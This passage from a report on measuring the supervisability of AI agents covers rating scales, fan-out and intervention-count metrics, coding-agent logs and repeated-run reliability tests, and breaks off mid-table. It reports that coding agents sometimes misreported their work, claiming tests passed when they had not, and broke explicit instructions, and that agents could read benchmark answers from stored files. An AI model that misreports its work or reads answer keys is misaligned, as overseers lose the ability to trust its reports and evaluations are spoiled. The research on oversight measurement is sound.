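As of December 2026, we know of no published scale for rating how easy an AI agent is to supervise, although one may exist under another name. Three works from 2026 come close.

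The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has the most similar questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) bases the scale on a theory of joint activity that lists eight qualities of a good partner. These include making its intentions obvious, being dependable, knowing its own limits and responding to direction. After working with an AI system, people rate their agreement with 14 statements from 1 to 6, including one about whether the agent made its goal clear. The questionnaire covers much more than the perceived system predictability scale, which measures only how well users feel they can predict a system's behaviour.

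Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaire in three studies with 409 people. In one, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi with another person and with two programs. One program followed rules derived from human play, while the other had learned its own style, which human partners find harder to interpret. The students rated the human partner 4.1 on average, the rule-based program 3.7 and the self-taught program 2.4. The other studies covered a chatbot that helped people check facts and a route planner for electric cars.

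The scale clearly separates partners that people find easy to work with from those they don't. Its scores also correlate strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average), so it may partly measure a general good impression. Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to link the scores to task performance and error rates. The scale also doesn't set a standard for how well the work must be done, as a test pilot's landing task does.

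In a companion questionnaire on teamwork, the students rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the human partner, 4.7 with the rule-based program and 4.6 with the self-taught one, although they thought the three partnerships were very different. People who supervise agents might likewise rate their own vigilance about the same whether they had watched well or badly, which would make those ratings a poor measure of vigilance.

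*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the course that the British air traffic company NATS uses to train new controllers under national regulations. Each AI agent directs simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors watch, grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and write a report explaining each grade. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area.

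Carvell and colleagues first checked whether instructors agreed with one another by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was moderate to strong (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement about ranking), and they agreed as much about agents as about trainees. In January 2025, the instructors rated Falcon, an agent that searches for the best flight paths, satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, was not satisfactory in any category. Hawk's developers used the instructors' comments to revise it, and in August it passed every category except safety.

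Hawk failed on safety even though no aircraft came too close to another. Controllers have to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot reacts slowly, and the instructors found six cases in which Hawk had relied on things going as expected. Their expert judgement identified a weakness that a count of incidents would have missed, much as a test pilot can find fault with an aircraft after landing it accurately.

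However, the instructors were examiners who judged how well the agent did the job. They did not have to notice a problem and step in before it caused harm. A competent agent could still be hard to supervise if its plans were difficult to follow. Carvell and colleagues also left human factors and communication out of the assessment, and a supervisor would depend heavily on communication.

The third work, *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an AI model could replace human raters by predicting the workload they would report. In the study, 162 people drafted emails, shopped on a website or solved a mystery with a chatbot, and then filled in the NASA-TLX. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, a more complex one and one with needless obstacles, such as item names that appeared only when the mouse passed over them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave its own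 ratings.

The model's forecasts were best when the researchers told it to imagine being a person and had it carry out the task first. In the chatbot task, its average ratings then correlated with people's at 0.83. This correlation is across the averages for all six subscales, so it is probably high partly because some ratings are easy to predict, such as the low rating for the physical effort of typing.

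The model also rated both altered versions as harder than the ordinary one, but its ranking of the two often differed from people's. On the shopping website, people found the needless obstacles more taxing, while the model gave the higher score to the more complex purchase. A designer choosing between two interfaces for a supervisor would need that ranking to be right. The participants also did the tasks themselves, and nobody had to catch an agent's mistakes. Kuo and colleagues intend the method to help developers improve a design before they recruit people, not to replace studies with human participants.

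### A decision tree for the price update

The following tree shows one way to adapt Cooper and Harper's questions to the shop. It is only an illustration, and nobody has checked its scores against the errors that supervisors catch.

As in flight testing, the evaluator sets the standards beforehand. For the desired result, the employee must correct every wrong price before a customer places an order at that price, spend no more than 20 minutes supervising, and interrupt sound work no more than once. For an adequate result, the employee may leave up to two wrong prices uncorrected, spend up to 45 minutes supervising, and interrupt sound work up to three times.

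| Question | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supervisor stop and correct the agent in time? | If not, 10 | The agent goes on changing pages after the stop command, or the old prices cannot be restored before customers order |
| Does the supervisor reach the required result with tolerable effort? | If not, 7, 8 or 9 | More than two wrong prices remain, or the employee can find them only by an exhausting check of every page |
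| Is the agent satisfactory without improvement? | If not, 4, 5 or 6 | The prices are right, but only because the employee wrote a rule for packs and checked the work in batches |
| | If so, 1, 2 or 3 | The agent points out the 12 packs in its plan and asks which price to use, and a brief check is enough |

Within each group, the score gets worse as the employee has to compensate more.

The employee who opened ten pages and found nothing wrong would answer yes to all three questions and might give the agent a 2. The evaluator then reveals the 12 wrong prices. The required result was not achieved, so the answer to the second question becomes no and the score is at least 7. On the next run, the employee adds a rule for packs and checks the work in batches. Every price is right, but supervising takes 35 minutes and considerable effort, so the agent gets a 5.

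The 12 missed errors do not lead to a 10 here because the stop command and the undo function worked, and the employee did not know they were needed. This choice is debatable, since nobody can correct an error they have not seen, and a stricter tree would give a 10 whenever a serious error went unnoticed. The milder tree helps a developer tell a broken stop button from an unreadable log, but a buyer might reasonably prefer the stricter one.

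Supervisors could answer one question at a time on a computer, without knowing which scores it leads to. This would make it harder to pick a number first and justify it afterwards. In Wierwille and colleagues' experiments, pilots who answered this way gave ratings as sensitive as those given on paper. The students' experience with the robots suggests that the questions should also name the actual task, as the examples about packs and prices do.

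The tree has no separate question about surprise, because a surprise matters only as much as its consequences. If the agent unexpectedly emails every customer about the new prices, the employee cannot take the messages back, and the answer to the first question is no. If it unexpectedly rewrites product descriptions on 30 pages, the employee can restore them, but finding them all may take more than a tolerable amount of effort. A single harmless rewording might only make the employee check the next batch more closely, but that could still change the rating from 2 to 4.

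The employee should therefore record surprises separately from the score, noting what they expected, what the agent did and how they found out. How they found out matters most for interpreting the count, because it shows how closely they were looking. Surprises they discover only when the evaluator reveals the errors should go in a separate column.

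## The case for counting what supervisors do

The employee who opened ten pages and found nothing wrong would give the agent a good score on almost any questionnaire. People who distrust such scores would record what supervisors do: how often they step in, how long each correction takes, and how long they leave the agent alone between interventions. A count doesn't depend on the supervisor's memory or on how they interpret a word like "tolerable". Counts are also easy to collect, because the software that runs an agent can log every message, approval and stop.

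Robotics researchers developed measures of this kind in the early 2000s to find out how many robots one person could run at once.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A robot that nobody attends to usually does its job less and less well. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set a minimum acceptable level of performance and measured how long a robot stays above it without attention. This is its neglect time. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to an acceptable level, including the time it takes to work out what is wrong. The two give the fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can run:

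fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can update prices for 12 minutes before it needs help, and the shop's employee then needs 3 minutes to correct it. Each agent takes up 3 of every 15 minutes, or a fifth of the employee's time, so five agents would keep the employee fully occupied. The formula gives the same result, 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. The "plus one" is the agent that the employee is helping while the other four run.

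Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in a simulated maze. Eight people each ran eight races, with 18 robots available and ten targets to find. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, others bounced off and tried again, and the most capable planned a route around the obstacles they could sense. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners.

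Olsen and Wood then estimated how much effort each interaction took by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. The estimate was nearly the same for all three types (between 2.8 and 3.1), as it should have been, because the controls were identical. When the researchers reduced the display's resolution so that people had to scroll, the estimate rose by 25 to 46 per cent, so it could be used to detect a worse interface without asking anyone to fill in a form.

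Fan-out also depended on how hard people tried. In earlier sessions, some paid volunteers made little effort, and their fan-out was low even though the videotapes showed they could have done better. Prizes for the fastest players raised fan-out and made it more uniform. An employer who compared agents by fan-out would need to know that the supervisors were equally motivated.

### Waiting and lost awareness

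The simple formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs help. In practice, an agent may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

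If each agent in the shop waits 1 minute for its turn and another 2 minutes before the employee notices it, the fan-out is 12 ÷ (3 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 3. The employee can run three agents instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. On average, aircraft spent 35 seconds waiting their turn and 264 seconds waiting because the operator had not realised they needed help. These lapses in awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by 36 to 67 per cent. The reduction was still 36 per cent with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.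 Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of aircraft that needed them, although a count of their actions would have made them look diligent.

The experimenters could time these lapses because the simulation recorded when each aircraft needed attention. An agent's log may not record this. When the shop's agent enters a single-item price for a pack of six, it keeps working at full speed, and nothing marks the end of its neglect time. An analyst who measured neglect time as the time between interventions would count a whole afternoon as sound work. If the supervisor never intervened, the interaction time would be zero and the fan-out infinite.

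Neglect time depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a supervisor, by placing robots at random and timing how long they made progress, but the results were consistently too high. In real use, people redirected the robots early because they saw dead ends coming or didn't trust the robots to get around an obstacle.

Logs also don't show what a supervisor is thinking about between commands. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an observer cannot tell whether a user is daydreaming or concentrating on the robot. They suggest giving the user a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and treating the amount completed as a sign of how much attention the robot leaves free. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme describe the same problem in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Between interactions, the operator might be working out which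 vehicle to help next or just watching them all, and telling the two apart would require knowing the operator's intentions.

### Weighting interventions by effort

A plain count gives a brief pause the same weight as an hour spent rewriting the agent's instructions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes them with six levels of intervention, ordered by the mental effort they need. The table applies the levels to the shop.

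| Level | What the supervisor does | In the price update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects its output, and lets it resume later | Pauses the agent until a colleague has confirmed the price list |
| 2 | Takes over for a while, or changes the outcome of one case | Types the right price on one page |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for the current case | Gives the agent a rule for the packs in this batch |
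| 4 | Changes a rule to explore what happens | Tries the rule on three pages and studies the results |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a future period or type of case | Sets different pack prices for next week's sale |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Holds back the new prices until a second agent has corrected the newsletter that quotes them |

Effort rises with how much the supervisor has to plan and how far ahead they have to think. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the system resumes its normal work. Some truck drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant when cars join the motorway close in front of them, then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would instead suspend the assistant for a set time. If a driver pressed it at every junction, that would suggest the assistant itself needed changing. A log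 of repeated interventions can therefore help a developer find a fault, regardless of what it shows about the supervisor.

Herrmann derived the order from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and has not tested it on users. The order could easily be wrong in particular cases, since typing 200 prices by hand (level 2) would tire most people more than writing one rule (level 3). The levels also start once the supervisor has decided to act, so they leave out the effort of noticing that something is wrong, which was the hard part with the packs.

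Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, go further and combine the burden of supervision with the value of the work in a single score, the Agentic Oversight Index (AOI):

AOI = U − λP

U is the value of the agent's work minus its running costs, compressed to between −1 and 1 with the hyperbolic tangent function. P is the burden on the supervisor divided by the burden of doing the job without the agent. A P of 0.2 means the supervisor has a fifth of the work they would have without the agent, and a P above 1 means the agent creates more work than it saves. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of burden lowers the score. In Wu and colleagues' sketch, the burden is a weighted sum of how often the supervisor intervenes, how long they supervise, how difficult their decisions are, and how much auditing and responsibility they take on.

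Suppose the price update is worth £50 after running costs, and the evaluator also picks £50 as the reference amount for the compression, so U is 0.76. Doing the job by hand would take 100 minutes, and the evaluator counts only time as burden. A careful supervisor spends 50 minutes, so P is 0.5. A hurried one spends 20 minutes, so P is 0.2, but misses wrong prices, which reduces the value to £25 and U to 0.46. With λ at 0.5, the careful run scores 0.51 and the hurried run 0.36. With λ at 2, the hurried run scores higher, at 0.06 compared with −0.24 for the careful run.

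Wu and colleagues describe their formulas as illustrative and leave λ, the four weights, the reference amount, the human-only baseline and the way to score difficulty and responsibility to the evaluator. Keeping value and burden apart prevents a useless agent from getting a good score merely by needing little attention. But the evaluator has to know the true value of the work. If nobody had found the wrong prices, the hurried run would have kept its U of 0.76 and, with λ at 0.5, scored 0.66, well above the careful run.

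### What the logs of coding agents show

Most field data on supervision come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch on full auto-approval instead. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40 per cent.

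Interruptions rose as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic thinks users change strategy with experience, from checking each action in advance and seldom needing to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. Someone who saw only the approval figures might think users become careless with experience, or stricter if they saw only the interruption figures. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

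Many interruptions had little to do with the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent users had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed their minds about what they wanted. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks about the pack prices may save the employee an interruption, but answering still takes effort, which a count of interruptions would not include.

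Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes this better evidence of an improving agent than the falling count alone would be. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both the user and Claude missed would have lowered the intervention count and raised the success rate.

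Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied corrections in 20,574 sessions with several companies' agents, drawn from 1,639 software projects. They had an AI model search the sessions for breakdowns, meaning points where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted and the developer objected. The model found 16,118, and human reviewers confirmed 93 per cent of a sample of 200. There were about 13 breakdowns per 100 user turns when developers used an agent inside a code editor, and 5 per 100 on the command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. In 38 per cent of breakdowns the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23 per cent it had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a test had passed when it hadn't.

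Only 9 per cent of the breakdowns had a resolution that was visible in the log. Of these, 91 per cent were resolved after the developer pushed back, 6 per cent when the developer took over the work, and 3 per cent when the agent corrected itself. The study includes a breakdown only if the developer objected to something, so it leaves out errors that the agent quietly repaired, that the developer fixed by hand without comment, or that nobody saw. The 91 per cent figure is therefore not the share of all an agent's errors that users have to correct.

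The overall rate depends just as much on definitions. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of command-line sessions in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41 per cent of turns. More than two-thirds of their own command-line sessions come from the same collection, yet they report only 5 breakdowns per 100 turns. Much of the gap is probably due to their stricter standard, since they required quoted evidence for every breakdown and discarded nearly half of the candidates.

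The counts carry some information. When a session had a breakdown, the next session in the same project also had one 52 per cent of the time. After a session without a breakdown, the figure was 34 per cent. Some lasting factor contributed to this difference, but it could have been the agent, a difficult project or a developer who was quick to complain.

Differences in skill also make it harder to interpret how often supervisors direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that experts directed the agent less often than novices and got better results. A novice's message led to about 5 actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert's. Novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and people of intermediate skill or above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. Claude rated people's expertise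 partly on how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, so the rating isn't fully independent of how well the session went.

Approvals are as hard to interpret as interruptions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents, then surveyed 115 more. Participants said they considered how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and much warier of sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. But how closely they checked requests also varied with their trust in the agent and with time pressure, so two identical approvals in a log may reflect different levels of scrutiny.

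Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also mention an experiment in which people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped an agent's task. A refusal can be ambiguous too, since the user may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach. Most of the interviewees came through the researchers' professional networks or similar deliberate recruitment, and they described their own habits, which may be less consistent than they remember.

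### Matching counts to errors

The table shows five invented runs of the price update. An intervention here is any time the supervisor stops the agent, corrects it or gives it a new rule.

| Agent and supervisor | Wrong prices entered | Interventions | Wrong prices corrected | Interventions in sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive supervisor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive supervisor | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
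| Unreliable agent, skilled supervisor who writes one rule for all the packs | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Unreliable agent, careful supervisor who corrects each page | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Reliable agent, nervous supervisor | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |

A single intervention could mean that the agent was good, that supervision failed or that the supervisor made an expert correction. Twelve could mean that the agent kept making mistakes or that the supervisor kept interrupting it for no reason. The evaluator can tell the runs apart only by knowing how many wrong prices there were. The inattentive supervisor corrected 1 in 12, while the others corrected all of theirs. The last column is also necessary, because a supervisor could catch every error by stopping the agent on every page.

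Even these columns leave out time and severity. Correcting a price after 30 customers have paid it is worth much less than correcting it at once, and a pack sold at a sixth of its price does more harm than one mispriced by a penny. An evaluator would need to record when each error occurred, when the supervisor corrected it and how much it cost before then.

In everyday use, nobody has a full list of the errors. To get one, someone can check all 200 pages after the run, or an experimenter can use seeded faults. The agent's own summary can't replace this, because the agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions often misreported their work. A full check takes a lot of work, but an evaluator could do it for a random sample of runs, including some in which the supervisor never stepped in. Checking only the runs with interventions would miss the worst lapses.

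A complete list of errors would still not explain why a supervisor missed them. The inattentive supervisor in the table might have been bored, rushed or looking at an unreadable log, and each cause would need a different remedy. For this reason, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) argue in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* that measuring observable behaviour is not enough. They recommend at least one measure from each of five classes: mission success, the machine's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the states that drive that behaviour (such as workload and situation awareness), and how well person and machine work together. Workload questionnaires would return under the fourth class. When they reviewed their own laboratory's experiments, they found that it had regularly recorded reaction times and decision accuracy but had neglected to measure how operators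 divided their attention.

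## The case for testing the agent without a supervisor

Ratings and intervention counts both depend partly on the supervisor. Supporters of the third view therefore leave the supervisor out. They treat predictability as a property of the agent that a test team can measure by running the agent many times and checking the results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They drew on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. Predictability, in their narrow sense, is whether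 the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure outcome consistency, the test team runs each task several times and works out the share of runs that succeed, p. The task's score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. The table shows two invented agents that each attempt five kinds of price update five times.

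| Task | Agent A: successes | Agent A: consistency | Agent B: successes | Agent B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 5 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Sale items | 5 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Gift cards | 5 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Packs of six | 0 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Prices in euros | 0 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |
| Overall | 15 of 25 | 1 | 15 of 25 | 0.04 |

Both agents succeed 60 per cent of the time. An employee who knows agent A's pattern can price the packs and the euro items by hand and leave the rest to the agent. No such plan works with agent B, because even someone who had watched it for months could do no better than predict success every time, and would be right in 15 runs out of 25. An agent's consistency therefore limits how well anyone can predict from the task alone whether it will succeed, which is the best reason for measuring consistency.

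The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Early versions of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four readers spotted the mistake, which Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The corrected formula gives four successes in five a score of 0.36, so older consistency figures can't be compared with current ones.

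### Confidence as a warning of failure

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. To measure discrimination, they paired every successful run with every failed one and calculated the share of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

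Suppose the price agent succeeds in three runs, with stated confidence of 90, 80 and 60, and fails in two, with 85 and 50. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. By confidence, the success at 90 ranks above both failures, while the successes at 80 and 60 each rank above only the failure at 50. Discrimination is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. An employee who reviewed only the run with the lowest confidence would find the failure at 50 and miss the one at 85.

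Calibration is a separate measure of whether stated confidence matches the success rate. This agent is overconfident, because its confidence averages 73 per cent but it succeeds in 60 per cent of runs. An agent with the same success rate that reported 60 per cent confidence after every run would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify which runs had failed.

The paper's overall predictability score is meant to reward both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. But the agent in the example scores 0.76, the same as the agent that always reports 60 per cent confidence. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and always reports 95 per cent confidence scores 0.95. A rising score may therefore mean only that the agent succeeds more often. The most accurate agent on the Princeton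 tracker, with a success rate of 80 per cent, has a predictability score of 0.81 but discrimination of only 0.54.

### Whether reliability rose with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

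The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions to include the typos and sentence fragments of a hurried user, changed data formats, and made tool calls fail at random. They turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions across runs but in a different order. Most recovered well from tool failures, though some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

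The results also depended heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Later studies confirm that an agent's average success rate can obscure how seldom it repeats its successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, each run 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5 per cent and Kimi-K3 had 57.4 per cent, a gap of 9 points. But Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5 per cent of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on only 17.6 per cent, a gap of 30 points. In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported on seven models that each attempted 100 coding tasks five times. The best model averaged 67.3 per cent, with partial credit for incomplete work, but on 80 of the tasks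 no model earned full credit in all five runs. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so there would probably be fewer such failures in everyday work.

Other results suggest that consistency can come with capability. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the leading models' success rates fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points when a task counted as solved only if all five runs succeeded, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3 points. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), ranking agents by success on all five runs gave nearly the same order as ranking them by single-run success, with a correlation of 0.90. So the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found holds for their models and tasks but is not a general rule.

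A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They acknowledge that if the current trend continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in about three years, but they doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

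### The advantages of leaving people out

Tests without supervisors are cheap and easy to repeat, and no supervisor's mood can affect the score. Li and colleagues' design required 10,140 runs per model, whereas a handling-qualities test may use three to six pilots. People also learn from a test, so an employee who has found wrong prices on packs will look for packs the next time. A test team can reset the agent and the website before every run. A developer can repeat the whole test overnight after each change to the model.

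Identical tasks also let evaluators separate the agent's contribution from the task's. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated the same 50 tasks under the same conditions. The steadiest agent's score changed on 18 per cent of them, and the least steady agent's on 46 per cent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a way to distinguish variation between runs, differences between tasks and uncertainty in the estimate, whereas a supervisor's rating after one afternoon mixes all three.

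But these tests have their own sources of error. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could read the correct answers in a stored file or look them up on websites that hosted the benchmark. The team blocked both for the final version. The safety scores also depend on an AI model's judgement of which rules the agents broke.

### Consistent agents that still baffle their supervisors

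Agent A in the table has a perfect consistency score and gets every pack wrong. Its regularity helps an employee who knows about the packs, but one who doesn't will be as surprised as if the agent had failed at random. Real agents can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents got no task of one type right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of another agent that succeeds 71.1 per cent of the time.

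Similarly, an agent's confidence is useful only to a supervisor who sees and acts on it. Suppose the price agent scores its confidence in each of the 200 pages, and the 12 faulty pages get the lowest scores. Discrimination is perfect, so an employee who opens the 12 lowest-scoring pages will find every error. But the scores don't help an employee who ignores them and opens ten pages at random, or one whose interface doesn't display them.

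Rabanser and colleagues asked for one confidence score per task, after the agent had finished. That score can help a supervisor decide which finished jobs to review, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to interrupt. The researchers leave open how displaying confidence affects users' trust, and warn that poorly calibrated statements may mislead people. They suggest testing whether users are better at judging an agent when they see its measured reliability instead of its own estimate.

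Rabanser and colleagues also argue that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the agent's work, because the reviewer can catch the agent's errors. Tests of the agent alone cannot establish whether the reviewer actually does. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues describe collaboration between agents and people as "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

### Recoverability and governability

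*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review by Pan, Hong and Xie, keeps the four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the world or retain memories. These additions bring the measures closer to a supervisor's work.

| Dimension | What to measure | In the price update |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | How long it takes to detect and repair a failure, and how often a rollback restores the earlier state | How long the wrong pack prices stay online, and whether the undo function restores all 12 pages |
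| Governability | Whether people can audit and limit the system's decisions over time, and trace or delete the data it keeps | Whether the log shows where each price came from, and whether the agent can edit anything except the price field |

Rabanser and colleagues left out repair time because they considered it a property of the surrounding infrastructure. But supervisability depends on the interface as well as the agent, and an employee who cannot undo a wrong price has the same problem whether the agent or the interface caused it.

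A test team can measure much of this without a supervisor. It could send the stop command at random moments, count the pages the agent changes afterwards, and check whether a rollback restores them all. Pan and colleagues also recommend a separate control that checks each action before it takes effect and that the agent cannot switch off. Evaluators would measure how many dangerous actions this control misses, how many false alarms it raises, and what share of unsafe actions it blocks in time. Under this scheme, an agent that stops and asks for help because its reasoning is incomplete has behaved reliably, although it would have failed if evaluators had only counted finished tasks.

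Detection time is harder to measure without a person. The test team can time how long software takes to flag a wrong pack price if the software compares every page with the price list. But when the employee has to notice the error, the result depends on the employee's attention and knowledge as well as on the agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting recovery success and "time to safety" alongside consistency and robustness. It keeps the measures separate and calls for setting minimum results before testing begins. With a minimum for each measure, a high consistency score could not make up for a failed stop command.

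Most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks or planted faults. Pan and colleagues argue that measuring failure rates in real use requires records of how much each system was used. They illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of work or the number of tool calls, but researchers lack a repository that links agents' failures to such figures. Even a complete record of disengagements would omit dangerous driving if nobody took over.

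## Does feeling able to predict the agent mean being able to?

A supervisor who can foresee where an agent will go wrong knows which pages to check. If people who feel able to predict an agent usually can, an evaluator could measure predictability with a short questionnaire. The case for structured ratings depends on something like this being true, and supporters of the other two views doubt it. The best evidence so far comes from simple AI programs, aircraft cockpits and partly self-driving cars.

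### A questionnaire on felt predictability

The most direct test is in *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), which introduces a six-item scale for what this report calls felt predictability. Schuff and colleagues first asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict an AI system. One of them wrote that the same input should always give the same output, and that a system would become more predictable with experience.

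That answer gives two reasons a prediction can fail, so the scale has a facet for each. The epistemic facet covers whether the user has seen enough of the system, and the aleatory facet covers whether the system behaves consistently. These are separate because someone can know everything about a die and still be unable to predict the next throw. A third facet, effective predictability, is the user's overall sense of knowing what the system will do.

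In the shop, an employee who has watched the agent price only single items lacks epistemic predictability for packs, and could gain it by watching the agent price some. If the agent prices the same pack correctly one day and wrongly the next, the problem is aleatory, and more watching won't fix it.

People rate how much they agree with six statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the statements and gives invented ratings from the employee who opened ten correct pages.

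| Facet | Statement | Rating |
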